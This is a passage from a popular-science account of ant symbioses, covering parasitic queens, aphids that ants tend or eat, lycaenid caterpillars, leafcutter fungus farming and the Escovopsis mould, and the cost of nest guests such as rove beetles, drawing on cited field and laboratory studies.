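The mutants also have 28 small genetic changes elsewhere, any of which could in principle be the cause. The ants don't mate, so the researchers couldn't use crosses to find out, and the mutants don't show how a new parasite in a sexually breeding species would stop interbreeding with its host. They do weaken Wilson's case, because an ant with several traits of a workerless parasite can appear inside its parent colony without first becoming a separate species.

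Supergenes also affect queens in ants that reproduce sexually. In the moss ant *Leptothorax AF-erg*, some colonies have permanently wingless queens, and *A supergene converts queen-destined larvae into a novel caste in ants* traces the change to a supergene. *A Novel Supergene Controls Queen Size and Colony Social Organization* describes another in *Myrmica ruginodis*, whose genus includes several inquilines. Both make it more plausible that a single supergene could change a queen's body or way of life in a sexual species, though neither makes its carriers parasites.

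The workerless parasites that kill the host queen are harder to explain. Cheating queens could begin by joining colonies of their own species that readily adopt newcomers, but that route most naturally produces parasites that tolerate other queens. *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens in Colonies* looks for a possible starting point in ants whose colonies may contain several queens but only one that reproduces. To reproduce in such a colony, an outsider has to displace the queen that is already laying.

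## Giving the ants food: tended aphids and caterpillars

Aphids supply an ant colony with food, unlike beetles, large blue caterpillars and parasitic queens, which take food and labour from it. In return, ants guard and clean the aphids, and some ants look after aphid eggs through the winter. But ants also eat aphids, sometimes in large numbers, and how they treat an aphid depends heavily on how much sugar the colony needs.

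### Honeydew and how ants get it

Aphids drink plant sap, which is rich in sugar but low in amino acids, the building blocks of protein. They use mainly the amino acids and excrete much of the sugar as honeydew. *All sugars ain't sweet*, a study of the sugars that ants prefer, explains that this waste is valuable because adult workers live mostly on carbohydrates, while queens and larvae also need protein to make eggs and grow. In every ant species tested so far, colonies on a diet high in carbohydrate and low in protein outlived colonies on the opposite diet. Novgorodova (2015), in *Organization of honeydew collection by foragers of different species of ants*, calls honeydew one of the main energy sources for ants in the temperate zone.

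Workers get honeydew from an aphid by touching it. In *Aggressive mimicry coexists with mutualism in an aphid*, Salazar, Fürstenau and colleagues (2015) filmed this with *Tetramorium* ants and a Spanish root aphid, *Paracletus cimiciformis*. The ant waved its antennae over the aphid. The aphid kicked with its hind legs, released a droplet and pointed its rear end at the ant, which stopped waving and drank. Each pair repeated this between 8 and 28 times during the observation.

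At least one other insect, the wasp *Lysiphlebus fabarum*, imitates the ants' touch to get honeydew from black bean aphids, in which it also lays its eggs. Rasekh, Michaud and colleagues (2010), in *Ant Mimicry by an Aphid Parasitoid, Lysiphlebus fabarum*, found that females among aphids spent 32% of their time soliciting honeydew with ant-like movements of the antennae.

### What aphids gain

Ants drink honeydew straight from the aphids, which keeps the aphids cleaner. They also carry away dead aphids and shed skins, and attack predators. Earlier experiments cited by Offenberg (2001) found that ants defend black bean aphids and that attended colonies can multiply faster than unattended ones.

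Ant care can greatly improve the survival of aphid eggs. The yellow meadow ant, *Lasius flavus*, lives almost entirely underground and keeps aphids on grass roots around its nest. In winter it stores the black eggs of one root aphid, *Anoecia zirnitsi*, near its own brood. Parmentier and Wybouw (2025), in *Lasius flavus ants protect root aphid eggs from predators and pathogens*, put groups of five eggs in dishes with some nest soil, which naturally contains fungi. Half the dishes also held 30 workers each. After two months at 4°C, fungus had overgrown all 50 eggs in the dishes without ants, and none of them hatched. With ants, 44 of 50 hatched. Five of the six failures were in one dish, where the workers had left most of the eggs untended.

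The researchers used a soil-living rove beetle to test whether ants protect the eggs from predators. Without ants, the beetle damaged an average of 1.9 of the five eggs in 48 hours. With five workers present, it damaged none in eight trials. They used only five workers because the beetles did not survive among larger numbers.

Ants made no difference to hatching itself. Among healthy eggs that were almost ready to hatch, 41 of 50 hatched with ants and 40 of 50 without. The benefit therefore comes from keeping fungi and predators away, and its size in the wild depends on how common these are. Protection against fungi probably mattered more in the dishes than it would in the wild, since the researchers set them up to encourage infection.

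Workers recognise the eggs by a substance on the surface. They ignored clean glass beads but carried 13 of 20 beads coated with egg extract to safety, as they would an egg. Parmentier and Wybouw could not identify the substance, but it is not a hydrocarbon, so this differs from the chemical mimicry that beetles use. Workers of six other ant species showed no interest in the eggs.

The eggs provide no honeydew in winter, so any benefit to the ants has to come later. The young aphids walk to grass roots on their own, and in spring some may leave the nest and feed where a rival colony can milk them. Nobody has measured whether the colony that cared for the eggs gets enough honeydew back to make up for that care.

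The ants' protection is also imperfect. *May furtive predation provide enemy free space in ant-tended aphid colonies?* describes natural enemies that exploit tended aphids without provoking the ants. Aphids that rely on ants for protection may defend themselves poorly. Ide (2007) notes that *Aphis craccivora*, which ants tend only sometimes, rarely tries to escape from ladybird larvae even when no ants are present.

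### When there is nothing to guard against

If protection is the main benefit, ants should do little for aphids that have no enemies. Oliver, Leather and Cook (2012) counted black bean aphids on bean plants kept indoors with the plants' roots in water, in *Ant Larval Demand Reduces Aphid Colony Growth Rates in an Ant-Aphid Interaction*. Some plants were open to groups of 20 black garden ants, *Lasius niger*, and others had no ants. After a week, there were on average 132 aphids per pair of plants with ants and 147 per pair without, a difference that could easily be chance.

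Half the ant groups also had 20 larvae to feed. Their plants had 119 aphids, about 20% fewer than the plants without ants, a significant difference. Plants visited by ants without larvae had 146 aphids, almost the same as the plants without ants.

The larvae evidently changed what the workers took from the aphids, but the experiment does not show how. The workers may have eaten more aphids, although the researchers saw no predation, or they may have taken more honeydew, leaving the aphids with fewer resources for reproduction. Similar numbers of workers visited the plants in both cases, so the number of visitors doesn't explain the result.

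### Extra sugar turns tending into hunting

Offenberg tested whether ants eat more aphids when they have another source of sugar. He kept a colony of about 500 black garden ants on one island and black bean aphids on another, with a narrow bridge between them. A camera over the bridge recorded the returning ants. Those carrying honeydew had swollen abdomens, and those carrying aphids held them visibly in their jaws. He gave the colony honey, dead insects, both or neither, and repeated each diet three times with fresh aphids.

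Honey changed what the ants did but not how many crossed the bridge:

| Measure | Without honey | With honey |
|---|---|---|
| Returning ants carrying honeydew | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Returning ants carrying an aphid | 1.9% | 12.1% |
| Weight of aphids taken per half hour | 0.14 mg | 1.20 mg |
| Ants tending the aphids at the end | 125 | 14 |
| Weight of aphids left at the end | 199 mg | 100 mg |

When the ants had honey, they took more than eight times the weight of aphids as without it, and far fewer ants guarded the survivors. To check that the first colony wasn't unusual, Offenberg repeated the test with a second nest, whose ants took about 51 aphids an hour with honey and 12 without.

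Dead insects had no clear effect on tending or predation. This is surprising because a colony with plenty of other meat should have less reason to eat its aphids. Oliver and colleagues also found that earlier meals of chopped fly larvae made no difference. Offenberg suggests that sugar comes first because workers need it for everything they do, including hunting. A colony can use extra protein to raise more brood, so it may keep taking meat even when meat is plentiful.

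Ants may need time to respond to a new source of sugar. In a field experiment that Offenberg discusses, *Camponotus* ants did not abandon the treehoppers they were tending when experimenters offered them other sugar. But those ants had at most an hour to respond, while Offenberg's had about 16 hours before he began filming. A delay could keep a colony from abandoning its aphids for a source that soon runs out.

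### Marked and unmarked aphids

Ants also treat individual aphids differently. On chestnut trees, each black garden ant consistently tended one of two aphid species, even when its nestmates tended the other on the same tree. Workers ate fewer of the aphids that nestmates had already tended or taken honeydew from. This was true even within one aphid species, so the ants were not just choosing the tastier species.

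A chemical mark could explain this. According to Oliver and colleagues, ants mark aphids that produce honeydew and are more likely to eat unmarked ones. This lets a worker spare a productive aphid it has never milked. The mark shows only that an aphid has given honeydew before, so it could also protect one that has stopped.

When there were already many aphids per ant, workers on the chestnut trees also ate more of the aphids that experimenters introduced. A colony gains less from a new aphid when it already has more honeydew than its workers can collect.

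### Keep it or eat it?

A simple rule brings these results together. A colony does better by keeping an aphid as long as

honeydew per day × expected days − cost of tending > value as meat

All the terms must be in the same unit, such as their value to the colony. "Expected days" means how long the aphid will probably keep producing honeydew, and the cost of tending covers the workers' time and energy over that period. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule.

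| Aphid | Honeydew per day | Expected days | Cost of tending | Value if kept | Value as meat | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive adult | 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 6 | Keep |
| Adult that yields little | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Eat |
| Productive adult near the end of its life | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | Eat |
| Productive adult, colony has enough sugar | 0 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 6 | Eat |

An additional aphid produces as much honeydew as the others, but an ant colony that already has enough sugar has no use for more. If a colony can use 100 units of sugar a day and each productive adult aphid supplies 2, fifty adults meet the whole need, and the colony gains more from eating a fifty-first than from tending it. If an experimenter then provides 80 units of sugar a day as honey, ten adults can supply the rest. The other forty become surplus, even though they produce as much honeydew as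 before.

Workers could approximate this rule without calculating anything, by collecting less honeydew when the nest is full of sugar and by attacking unmarked aphids. The rule is too simple in one respect, because it treats today's need for sugar as permanent. A colony that ate all its aphids during a brief surplus would have none when the surplus ended, so it can benefit from keeping a reserve.

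It also predicts that other prey should protect aphids by making them less valuable as meat, but neither feeding experiment found this. Either ants value extra protein even when they have plenty, as Offenberg suggests, or they respond much more to the supply of sugar than to the supply of meat.

### Underground herds

The yellow meadow ant may follow something like this rule all year. For *Ants farm subterranean aphids mostly in single clone groups* (2012), Ivens, Kronauer and colleagues dug soil samples from the ant's mounds on a Dutch island and identified the aphids genetically. The ants keep the aphids in small chambers around the grass roots. Most chambers held only one aphid, though the roots could have fed many more.

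The researchers infer that the ants eat most of the young aphids and keep a few adults for honeydew. They compare this to dairy farming, in which farmers keep cows for milk and slaughter surplus calves for meat. The comparison fits because very young aphids give little honeydew and would compete with the adults for sap if too many survived. But the inference rests on low aphid numbers and older reports of ants eating aphids. The researchers did not measure how many young the ants ate, and they say laboratory experiments are needed to test the idea.

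Aphids can persist under such heavy losses because they reproduce by cloning. More than 95% of the chambers contained only one aphid clone, and the same clones mostly remained in a mound from year to year. When an ant eats a young aphid, the aphid's genetically identical relatives survive and reproduce under the colony's care, so the lineage can benefit even though the ants kill most of its members.

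Unlike free-living aphids, these root aphids also have an organ that holds honeydew for the ants. Such traits make them better livestock but, according to Ivens and colleagues, prevent them from living independently.

### Ants that keep aphids from leaving

When tending harms aphids more than it helps them, they could move to another plant, but ants can make this harder. Ants sometimes bite off aphids' wings, and their chemicals can stop wings from developing. *Ant semiochemicals limit apterous aphid dispersal* (Oliver, Mashanova and colleagues, 2007) showed that ant chemicals also make wingless aphids walk more slowly.

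Chemicals in ants' footprints slow the aphids that ants tend, according to the science journalist Ed Yong in *Ants herd aphids with tranquilisers in their footsteps* (2009). In five-minute films, aphids from two tended species walked about 30% more slowly on filter paper that ants had walked on than on clean paper. A third species, which has no ant partners, did not slow down.

The team also put aphids on a dead leaf, which they would normally leave to look for food. They left more slowly when ants were present, according to Imperial College London's *Herding aphids* (2007). This result matters more than the aphids' walking speed on paper because staying on a dead leaf keeps them from finding food.

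The aphids may respond this way because the chemicals signal that ants are nearby to guard them, so staying put could keep them safe. Or the ants may be holding the aphids back for the ants' own benefit, leaving them crowded on a deteriorating plant and exposed to parasitic wasps that get past the guards. Vincent Jansen, one of the researchers, favoured the second explanation, saying that the aphids "are manipulated to their disadvantage".

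The experiments show that aphids slow down, but not whether this reduces the number of offspring they have. The effect may depend on conditions, since staying near the ants that guard them is more useful where predators are common than where food is running out. To find out, researchers would need to compare the number of offspring produced by aphids that respond to the chemicals and by aphids that don't, both with and without predators.

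### An aphid that drinks from ant larvae

*Paracletus cimiciformis*, the root aphid that Salazar's team filmed, has two wingless forms on grass roots. One is round and green, and the other is flat and yellowish white. A single aphid of either form can produce both by cloning, so the two forms can be genetically identical.

Ants milk only the round form of the aphid, but in 3 of 12 filmed encounters they killed and ate it. The flat form pulls in its legs and lies still when an ant touches it. In all 12 encounters with this form, the ants picked it up, carried it into the nest, licked it and put it on the pile of larvae. There the aphid may pierce a larva with its mouthparts and drink the larva's blood.

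To confirm that the flat aphids were feeding, Salazar and colleagues looked for ant DNA inside them. They found it in 6 of 10 flat aphids that had spent a day with larvae, and only in those they had seen piercing a larva. They found none in round aphids kept with larvae. Many hours of observation produced no sign that workers fed the flat form mouth to mouth, as earlier writers had thought they did.

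The flat aphid gets into the nest by smelling like an ant larva. Its hydrocarbons resemble those of ant larvae more than those of the round form of its own species. The aphids tested came from laboratory cultures that had never been exposed to ants, so they must make these hydrocarbons themselves. The researchers also put extracts on small dummies and offered workers eight of each kind. The ants carried four dummies with flat-aphid extract to the brood chamber, three with larva extract, and none with round-aphid extract. The dummies did not move or have an aphid's shape, so the chemicals must have been enough to make the ants carry them.

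The disguise works better in some colonies than in others. Colonies of *Tetramorium semilaeve* took in 67 to 100% of the flat aphids and kept them for the five days of the test. Several colonies of other *Tetramorium* ants took in few or none, even though some of these colonies had contained flat aphids in the wild. The test aphids came from elsewhere, so they may have matched the larvae there rather than those in these colonies.

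A single *Paracletus* clone can therefore be both mutualist and parasite, giving the ants honeydew while feeding on their young. The researchers suggest that the flat form helps the clone survive heat, cold and drought deep in the nest, and later produces round aphids that supply honeydew again. The ants might then recover some of what the flat aphids took. But nobody has measured how much the feeding harms larvae, or how much honeydew the same colony later receives.

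### Caterpillars that feed their guards

Many caterpillars of the family Lycaenidae also feed ants. The large blues belong to this family, but they eventually eat the ants' brood or food. Caterpillars of the imperial blue, *Jalmenus evagoras*, eat acacia leaves in eastern Australia and stay on the tree, where *Iridomyrmex mayri* ants guard them. The caterpillars cannot survive without these ants, and feed them a secretion that contains sugars and amino acids.

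Hojo, Pierce and Tsuji argued in 2015 that secretions from lycaenid caterpillars manipulate the behaviour of the ants that attend them. A drop could both nourish a worker and make it stay longer than the food alone would justify. Researchers could test this by giving some ants an artificial drop with the same sugars and amino acids. If those ants left sooner than ants that drank the real secretion, something besides its food value would be keeping the others there.

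A young caterpillar has to avoid attack before it can offer the ants much food. It hatches without two of the three kinds of organ that attract ants, and its mother may have grown up with a different colony. In *Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis are not facilitated by cuticular compounds alone*, Zemeitat, Coquilleau and colleagues (2025) asked whether the caterpillar needs the right colony odour.

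Researchers first soaked strips of filter paper in washings from ants or large caterpillars and offered each strip to eight workers. The workers bit strips more often when the washings came from ants of another colony, or from caterpillars that another colony had tended. They dragged strips most often when the washings came from caterpillars on their own tree, perhaps because ants sometimes carry young caterpillars to safety. So workers can distinguish caterpillars from ants, and familiar caterpillars from unfamiliar ones, by surface chemicals alone.

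In 52 trials with live caterpillars, workers were not clearly more aggressive towards those from another tree. They spent longer touching larger caterpillars with their antennae, whichever tree the caterpillars came from. Something about the live animals seems to have outweighed the unfamiliar odour that made workers bite the paper.

Food could explain this for the larger caterpillars, which also make vibrations that ants can detect, but it is a poor explanation for the small ones, which provide almost none. The small ones may carry a general caterpillar odour that prompts care in any colony, or too little colony odour for ants to tell where they came from. They were also too tiny to wash in sufficient numbers, so the two experiments used caterpillars of different ages, and age could account for some of the difference. Testing washings and live caterpillars of the same age would settle that,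 and playing caterpillar vibrations beside the scented paper would show whether the vibrations stop the biting.

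## Being grown as a crop: the fungi of leafcutter ants and their relatives

The fungi that some ants grow live on material the ants bring them, unlike aphids, which find their own food. Fungus-farming ants occur only in the Americas, and all 247 known species depend on their crop for food. Fifty-two of these species are leafcutters, most of which grow the same fungus, *Leucoagaricus gongylophorus*. Colonies of the leafcutter genus *Atta* can reach 5 to 10 million workers, according to *Hygienic Behavior, Liquid-Foraging, and Trophallaxis in the Leaf-Cutting Ants* (2009).

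### From leaf to food

Leafcutters use the fungus to turn leaves into food they can digest. Foragers cut up leaves and flowers, often more than 100 metres from the nest. *Atta* workers leave behind the leaf midribs, which are rich in lignin, the tough material in wood. In the nest, workers add the pieces to the garden, fertilise them with droplets of faeces, and plant them with tufts of fungus from older parts of the garden.

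The droplets contain enzymes that came from the fungus. In *Evidence of cellular adaptations in a fungal cultivar promoting resource exchange* (2025), Stelate and Shik explain that the fungus produces swollen cells called gongylidia, which contain nutrients and enzymes. Ants eat these cells and absorb the nutrients, but the enzymes pass through them undamaged. The ants carry the enzymes in their droplets to new leaves, where the enzymes begin to break down the leaves and their toxins.

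Stelate and Shik looked for a way the fungus could protect these enzymes before the ants eat them. They stained living cells to locate reactive oxygen species, by-products of metabolism that can damage cells. Ordinary fungal threads kept these by-products in the vacuole, a storage compartment, while gongylidia mostly kept them out of it. This would make the vacuole in gongylidia safer for enzymes, but the researchers did not measure the enzymes.

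The droplets also return nitrogen to the garden. *Reconstructing the functions of endosymbiotic Mollicutes in fungus-growing ants* (2018) proposes that bacteria in the ants' guts help by converting surplus arginine, a nitrogen-rich amino acid from the fungus, into ammonia. *Isolation and characterization of mollicute symbionts from a fungus-growing ant* (2025) found that two such bacteria can break down arginine in culture, though they may produce less ammonium inside an ant.

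Workers weed the garden by picking off the spores of other fungi and cutting out infected pieces, which they carry to a waste heap. They harvest the gongylidia and feed them to the larvae. Isotope tracing in *Disentangling nutritional pathways linking leafcutter ants and their co‐evolved fungal symbionts* (2018) showed that the crop grows quickly enough for nutrients from new leaves to reach the gongylidia within two days.

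When a young queen leaves to mate and found a colony, she carries some of the fungus in a pocket in her mouth and uses it to start her own garden.

### A crop inherited through queens

This inheritance ties the fungus's reproduction to the colony's. A garden that feeds more larvae lets the colony raise more young queens, and each queen takes some of the fungus with her. A strain that grew well but produced few gongylidia might spread through one garden, yet reach few new nests because its colony would raise few queens. If a colony dies before raising queens, its fungus normally leaves no daughter garden.

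The ants and their fungus don't always reproduce together. Only queens carry the fungus to new nests, so food used to raise males helps spread the ants' genes but not the fungus's. The fungus can also produce mushrooms, whose spores could spread it without a queen.

### From refuse heap to domesticated crop

In *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*, Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues (2024) built family trees from the DNA of 475 fungi and 276 ants and dated them with fossils. They concluded that ants began farming about 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact stopped photosynthesis for months. Fungi flourished on the dead matter, and ants that could live on fungi would have had an advantage. But the date is uncertain by about 13 million years either way, so it doesn't establish that the impact started farming.

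Ants and fungi may have lived together before ants began farming. The debris wall of a nest of *Wasmannia auropunctata*, a non-farming ant closely related to the farming ants, contained a fungus from one of the groups that farming ants grow. Ants may first have carried such fungi to their refuse heaps, eaten some of them, and only later begun to tend them. *Insect – fungus interactions* (2026) mentions a newer hypothesis, that ants took over an existing partnership between a fungus and another insect.

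Schultz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of farming:

| Kind of farming | Ant species | Approximate start (million years ago) | Crop found living without ants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 85 | 66 | Yes, in some cases |
| Yeast | 19 | 32 | Yes, in some cases |
| Higher, including leafcutters | 113 | 27 | No |
| Coral fungus | 30 | 21 | No |

Lower farmers grow loosely domesticated fungi on insect droppings, dry plant debris and bits of seed. About 27 million years ago, one of these fungi became fully domesticated. South America had been growing cooler and drier, and grassland and savannah had broken up the wet forests. Schultz and colleagues propose that some ants carried their forest fungi into dry country, where the crop could no longer interbreed with wild relatives and could accumulate changes that suited life in a garden. The timing fits, and people have domesticated plants by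 taking them outside their natural range, but neither is direct evidence of what the ants did.

Leafcutters appeared later still, an estimated 15 million years ago or so, according to *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* (Nygaard, Hu and colleagues, 2016).

### What the ants and the fungus lost

Nygaard and colleagues compared the genomes of seven species of farming ants and the genes of the fungi they grow. The ants cannot make arginine. The first farming ants probably lost the gene for the last step in making it, and several species still carry remnants of the gene for the step before. A broken copy of either gene would not have harmed an ant as long as its garden supplied arginine.

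The researchers suggest that this loss made farming irreversible, and no farming ant is known to have returned to hunting and gathering. But prey also contains arginine, so the missing genes may not be the only reason.

The domesticated fungi lost much of their ability to break down tough plant material. They have fewer enzymes for digesting carbohydrates than the fungus grown by the lower farmer *Cyphomyrmex costatus*, and they lack key lignin-digesting genes that this fungus still has. A fungus fed soft leaves has little use for these genes, which it would need to live on dead wood and leaf litter.

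Leal-Dutra, Vizueta and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic Signatures of Domestication in a Fungus Obligately Farmed by Leafcutter Ants*, estimated when the losses happened by counting groups of related genes that appeared or disappeared at each stage:

| Change in the crop's way of life | Gene groups lost | Gene groups gained |
|---|---|---|
| From living free to living with ants | 106 | 7 |
| From plain threads to gongylidia | 568 | 40 |
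| From debris to fresh leaves | 63 | 51 |

The counts are rough because they come from only eight genomes, three of them from the same species. Still, most of the losses seem to have come with full domestication, before the ants began to cut leaves. Farmed fungi have lost, or have fewer of, some genes for coping with stress and toxins.

*L. gongylophorus* depends on having ants, as some guest beetles do. Leafcutters also depend on having a fungus, but they can change crops. *L. gongylophorus* arose less than 10 million years ago, after the two main leafcutter genera, *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*, had separated. Nygaard and colleagues therefore conclude that leafcutters acquired it from other farming ants as a replacement for an earlier crop.

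### How the resident fungus keeps out rivals

A colony's fungus has some control over what the ants can grow. In *Mutualistic fungi control crop diversity in fungus-growing ants*, Poulsen and Boomsma (2005) put together pieces of fungus from neighbouring leafcutter colonies. The more the fungi differed genetically, the more strongly they rejected each other.

The ants' droppings had a similar effect. Compounds that make one strain incompatible with another survive digestion, so droppings from one colony's ants triggered an incompatibility reaction in another colony's fungus. Workers manure every new patch of garden as they plant it, which spreads compounds from the resident fungus that would hinder any rival strain reaching the nest.

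This benefits the resident fungus, and it may benefit the ants too, because competing strains could divert resources from producing food to fighting each other. A mixed garden might resist disease better, but the compounds in the droppings would act against a second strain even if it would help the colony.

The ants also help to exclude rivals by recognising and removing foreign fungus, but *The Role of Symbiont Genetic Distance and Potential Adaptability in Host Preference* (2011) notes that long exposure to a new strain can change which strain they prefer. Their preference is therefore at least partly learned, like their knowledge of the colony odour.

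New nests are easier for another fungal strain to enter. *Acromyrmex* queens sometimes start nests close together, and Poulsen told Scientist Live that young queens adopt a neighbour's fungus, but only during a very short period while they are founding the nest. This period may end once the first garden is growing and its compounds have reached the ants' droppings.

### Conflict over mushrooms

Mushrooms are the fungus's organs of sexual reproduction. They are useless to the ants as food and use resources that could have gone into the edible parts of the crop.

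In *Nutrition mediates the expression of cultivar-farmer conflict in a fungus-growing ant* (2016), Shik and colleagues tested how diet affects this conflict in *Mycocepurus smithii*, a lower farmer whose crop can still reproduce independently. Material rich in carbohydrates gave the most edible fungus but also the most mushrooms. A modest amount of protein suppressed the mushrooms, but more would have slowed the growth of the edible threads. The workers' foraging was consistent with a compromise between growing edible fungus and suppressing mushrooms.

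The ants could therefore influence their crop through what they fed it, but only by giving up some of the possible harvest. The researchers suggest that this trade-off has kept lower farming small. Jacobus Boomsma, who worked on the study, argues in *Crop domestication is a balancing act* (2016) that full domestication ended the conflict and made the large harvests of leafcutters possible.

Domesticated crops still produce mushrooms occasionally. Bizarria, Kooij and Rodrigues (2021), in *Climate Change Influences Basidiome Emergence of Leaf-Cutting Ant Cultivars*, listed 17 cases from the Brazilian city of Rio Claro, 14 of them new. The new cases all came from six nests that *Acromyrmex coronatus* had built in the forks of trees. The colonies were still active and foraging, so the mushrooms were not a sign of failing nests. Workers cut pieces from the mushrooms, sometimes removing the gills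 that carry the spores.

The researchers collected spores from some of the mushrooms and germinated them in dishes. The new fungus produced gongylidia, so *L. gongylophorus* has kept its ability to reproduce sexually. No one knows whether its spores ever start a new garden in nature. The mushrooms appeared in the warm, wet months. The researchers think climate change is making them more common, but the recent increase could also reflect closer observation.

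It is also unclear whether the ants or the fungus controls the number of gongylidia. Stelate and Shik raise the possibility that ants trigger them with a chemical, but favour a mechanism inside the fungus. The fungus can produce gongylidia in a dish without ants, so it doesn't need workers to trigger them, though workers might still be able to increase the yield.

### How dangerous is *Escovopsis*?

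*Escovopsis* is a group of moulds that attack the fungus that the ants grow. Surveys have found it in 18 to 75% of gardens, and many colonies that have it are healthy, although textbooks describe it as a devastating disease. *The fungus Escovopsis* (2025), by Elliot, Montoya and colleagues, traces much of this reputation to one influential earlier study, which infected *Atta colombica* colonies that were only six to eight weeks old.

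Colonies that young have tiny gardens and weaker defences than mature ones. The study also compared *Escovopsis* with another mould, *Trichoderma*, which seemed to do less harm. But the researchers could not recover the *Trichoderma* afterwards and did not report checking that its spores were alive, so the comparison may have been unfair. In later experiments, several species of *Escovopsis* and its relatives, some given at extremely high doses, did little damage to colonies.

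Workers respond quickly to an infection. In *Low Virulence of the Fungi Escovopsis and Escovopsioides* (2021), colonies with and without a queen threw out a large amount of waste on the first day after researchers added *Escovopsis moelleri* to their gardens. The researchers think the workers were removing the mould, perhaps not completely but well enough to return to other work. Adding a related mould, *Escovopsioides nivea*, did not change the amount of waste.

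Many farming ants also have chemical help. The waxy coating on *Acromyrmex* workers is made of bacteria that produce substances against *Escovopsis*, according to *Interactions at the Streptomyces – animal interface* (2026).

*Escovopsis* can penetrate and kill the crop's threads, but Elliot and colleagues knew of no study proving that it takes nutrients from them, and suggested that it might live on what the crop leaves behind. In July 2026, *Deciphering taxon-specific metabolic shifts during pathogenic fungal infection* reported that in six gardens infected with *Escovopsis weberi*, the mould used nutrients released when the garden's own fungi broke down leaves. It may therefore harm the crop partly by taking food that the crop has released.

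Elliot and colleagues conclude that *Escovopsis* is a mild parasite, since it uses the garden's resources and takes up the workers' time and energy. That is the best interpretation for mature colonies, although nobody has measured whether infection reduces the number of young queens they raise. Infection may still kill a new colony or one that is already failing.

### When the garden fails

The wrong strain can also destroy a garden. Researchers gave small groups of ants from two North American species, *Trachymyrmex septentrionalis* and *T. pomonae*, a type of fungus they don't normally grow. The ants tended it until the gardens collapsed, according to *Symbiosis, dysbiosis and the impact of horizontal exchange on bacterial microbiomes* (2024). A third species, *T. arizonensis*, can grow both types, and its colonies lived on one or the other for at least five years.

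Even leafcutters that grow the same species of fungus cannot always exchange gardens. In *Interaction between Workers during a Short Time Window* (2014), researchers gave *Acromyrmex* workers and pupae a piece of *Atta* garden. Across 12 groups of *A. octospinosus*, 58% of the young workers survived, and in four groups of *A. echinatior*, none lived more than five days after emerging. When *Atta* workers tended both the garden and the *Acromyrmex* pupae, 83% survived across six groups. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the young ants died partly because *Acromyrmex* workers were tending an *Atta* garden.

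A colony that loses its garden and cannot replace it will starve. The fungus has no known life outside the nest, so it dies with the colony unless young queens have already carried some away. This dependence offers a way to control leafcutters, which are serious pests of farms and plantations. *Selectively Targeting of Gardeners and Symbiotic Fungus in Leaf-Cutting Ant Colonies* (2026) examines the use of essential oils to attack either the workers or the fungus.

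Despite these risks, *L. gongylophorus* has spread widely with its farmers. Leafcutters of the genus *Atta* live from southern Argentina to northern Texas, and millions of workers may feed and weed the fungus in a single nest. The fungus has reached dry and open habitats where its forest ancestors probably could not have lived. But it can no longer live without ants, and workers cut down the mushrooms through which it could exchange genes with other strains.

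## Staying tolerated: what guests cost and why colonies do not remove them

Leafcutter ants keep their fungus because it feeds them. Many other guests give the colony nothing useful, and some eat its young, yet workers often fail to remove them. Removing guests has drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the guest does.

### Measuring the harm

The simplest measure of harm is how much brood a guest eats. Researchers can shut a guest in with eggs or larvae and count the survivors. But a guest may eat less when workers are there to guard the brood, and a colony can replace some of the workers it loses.

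The number of new queens and males a colony raises is a better measure of a guest's harm than the number of workers it loses, because new queens and males carry the colony's genes to other nests. A colony that loses a hundred worker larvae to a guest but still raises its usual number of queens and males has been harmed little in evolutionary terms.

Comparing colonies with and without a guest can also reveal indirect harm, such as extra work for the ants. But the colonies may have differed from the start. Large colonies hold more guests, so a guest can look harmless because it lives mostly in thriving nests. Adding guests to colonies chosen at random avoids this problem.

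### Do ants attack the costliest guests?

Attacking guests takes time and energy, so ants should do best by concentrating on the guests that harm them most. Von Beeren (2011, *Social integration of macroparasites in ant societies*) tested this in Malaysia with five species of rove beetle that live with two species of *Leptogenys* army ant. He starved each beetle for a day, then shut it in a box with one ant larva for another day. He also watched 50 encounters between each beetle and workers in a laboratory nest. His aggression index was the number of aggressive encounters minus the number of peaceful ones, divided by the total, so it could range from −1 (all peaceful) to 1 (all aggressive).

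| Beetle | Host | Larvae killed | Median aggression index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maschwitzia ulrichi* | *L. distinguenda* | 120 of 125 | 0.20 |
| *Witteia dentilabrum* | *L. distinguenda* | 21 of 26 | 0.28 |
| *Togpelenys gigantea* | *L. distinguenda* | 0 of 3 | −0.48 |
| *Parawroughtonilla hirsutus* | *L. borneensis* | 0 of 12 | −0.32 |
| *Leptogenonia roslii* | *L. borneensis* | 2 of 17 | −0.36 |

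Of 52 larvae kept without beetles, only two died. The ants treated the two beetle species that killed larvae more harshly than the others. These two mostly hid in the refuse, and when the colony moved, they usually followed after the last ants had left. The other three species lived inside the nest and moved with the ants.

The results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence that one host treats its parasites according to how much they harm it. *L. borneensis* tolerated both of its beetles, so it may just be a less aggressive ant. Only *L. distinguenda* treated its beetle species differently from one another, and three beetles from a single colony represent the one species it tolerated. The test also measured what a beetle could do when alone with a larva, but in the laboratory nests von Beeren never saw the two predators eat brood, because workers drove them away.

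A larger test with European red wood ants had mixed results. Parmentier, Dekoninck and Wenseleers (2016), in *Do well-integrated species of an inquiline community have a lower brood predation*, gave guests five ant eggs each and recorded whether they had eaten any after a day. They also recorded how many of each guest's first 20 contacts with workers turned aggressive. Across 17 guest species, the ants were not clearly more aggressive towards those that ate eggs more often.

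More harmful guests do not always meet more aggression from workers. The larva of the leaf beetle *Clytra quadripunctata* lives in a hard case and seals the opening with its head when ants attack. Two thirds of these larvae ate eggs, but only 1% of their contacts with workers were aggressive. For the spider *Mastigusa arietina*, 73% of contacts were aggressive, although only 10% of the spiders ate eggs. All 15 of the spiders that researchers put into laboratory nests died.

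Among the eight rove beetles in the study, however, the ants tended to be more aggressive to species that ate eggs more often (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). This agrees with the Malaysian result. But even strong aggression didn't always keep the beetles from the brood. In *Thiasophila angulata*, 98% of beetles ate eggs, and workers were aggressive in 45% of contacts. Yet when these beetles could spread through a nest of six chambers, 37% ended up in the brood chamber, about twice the share expected by chance. Seven out of ten still ate eggs with five workers present.

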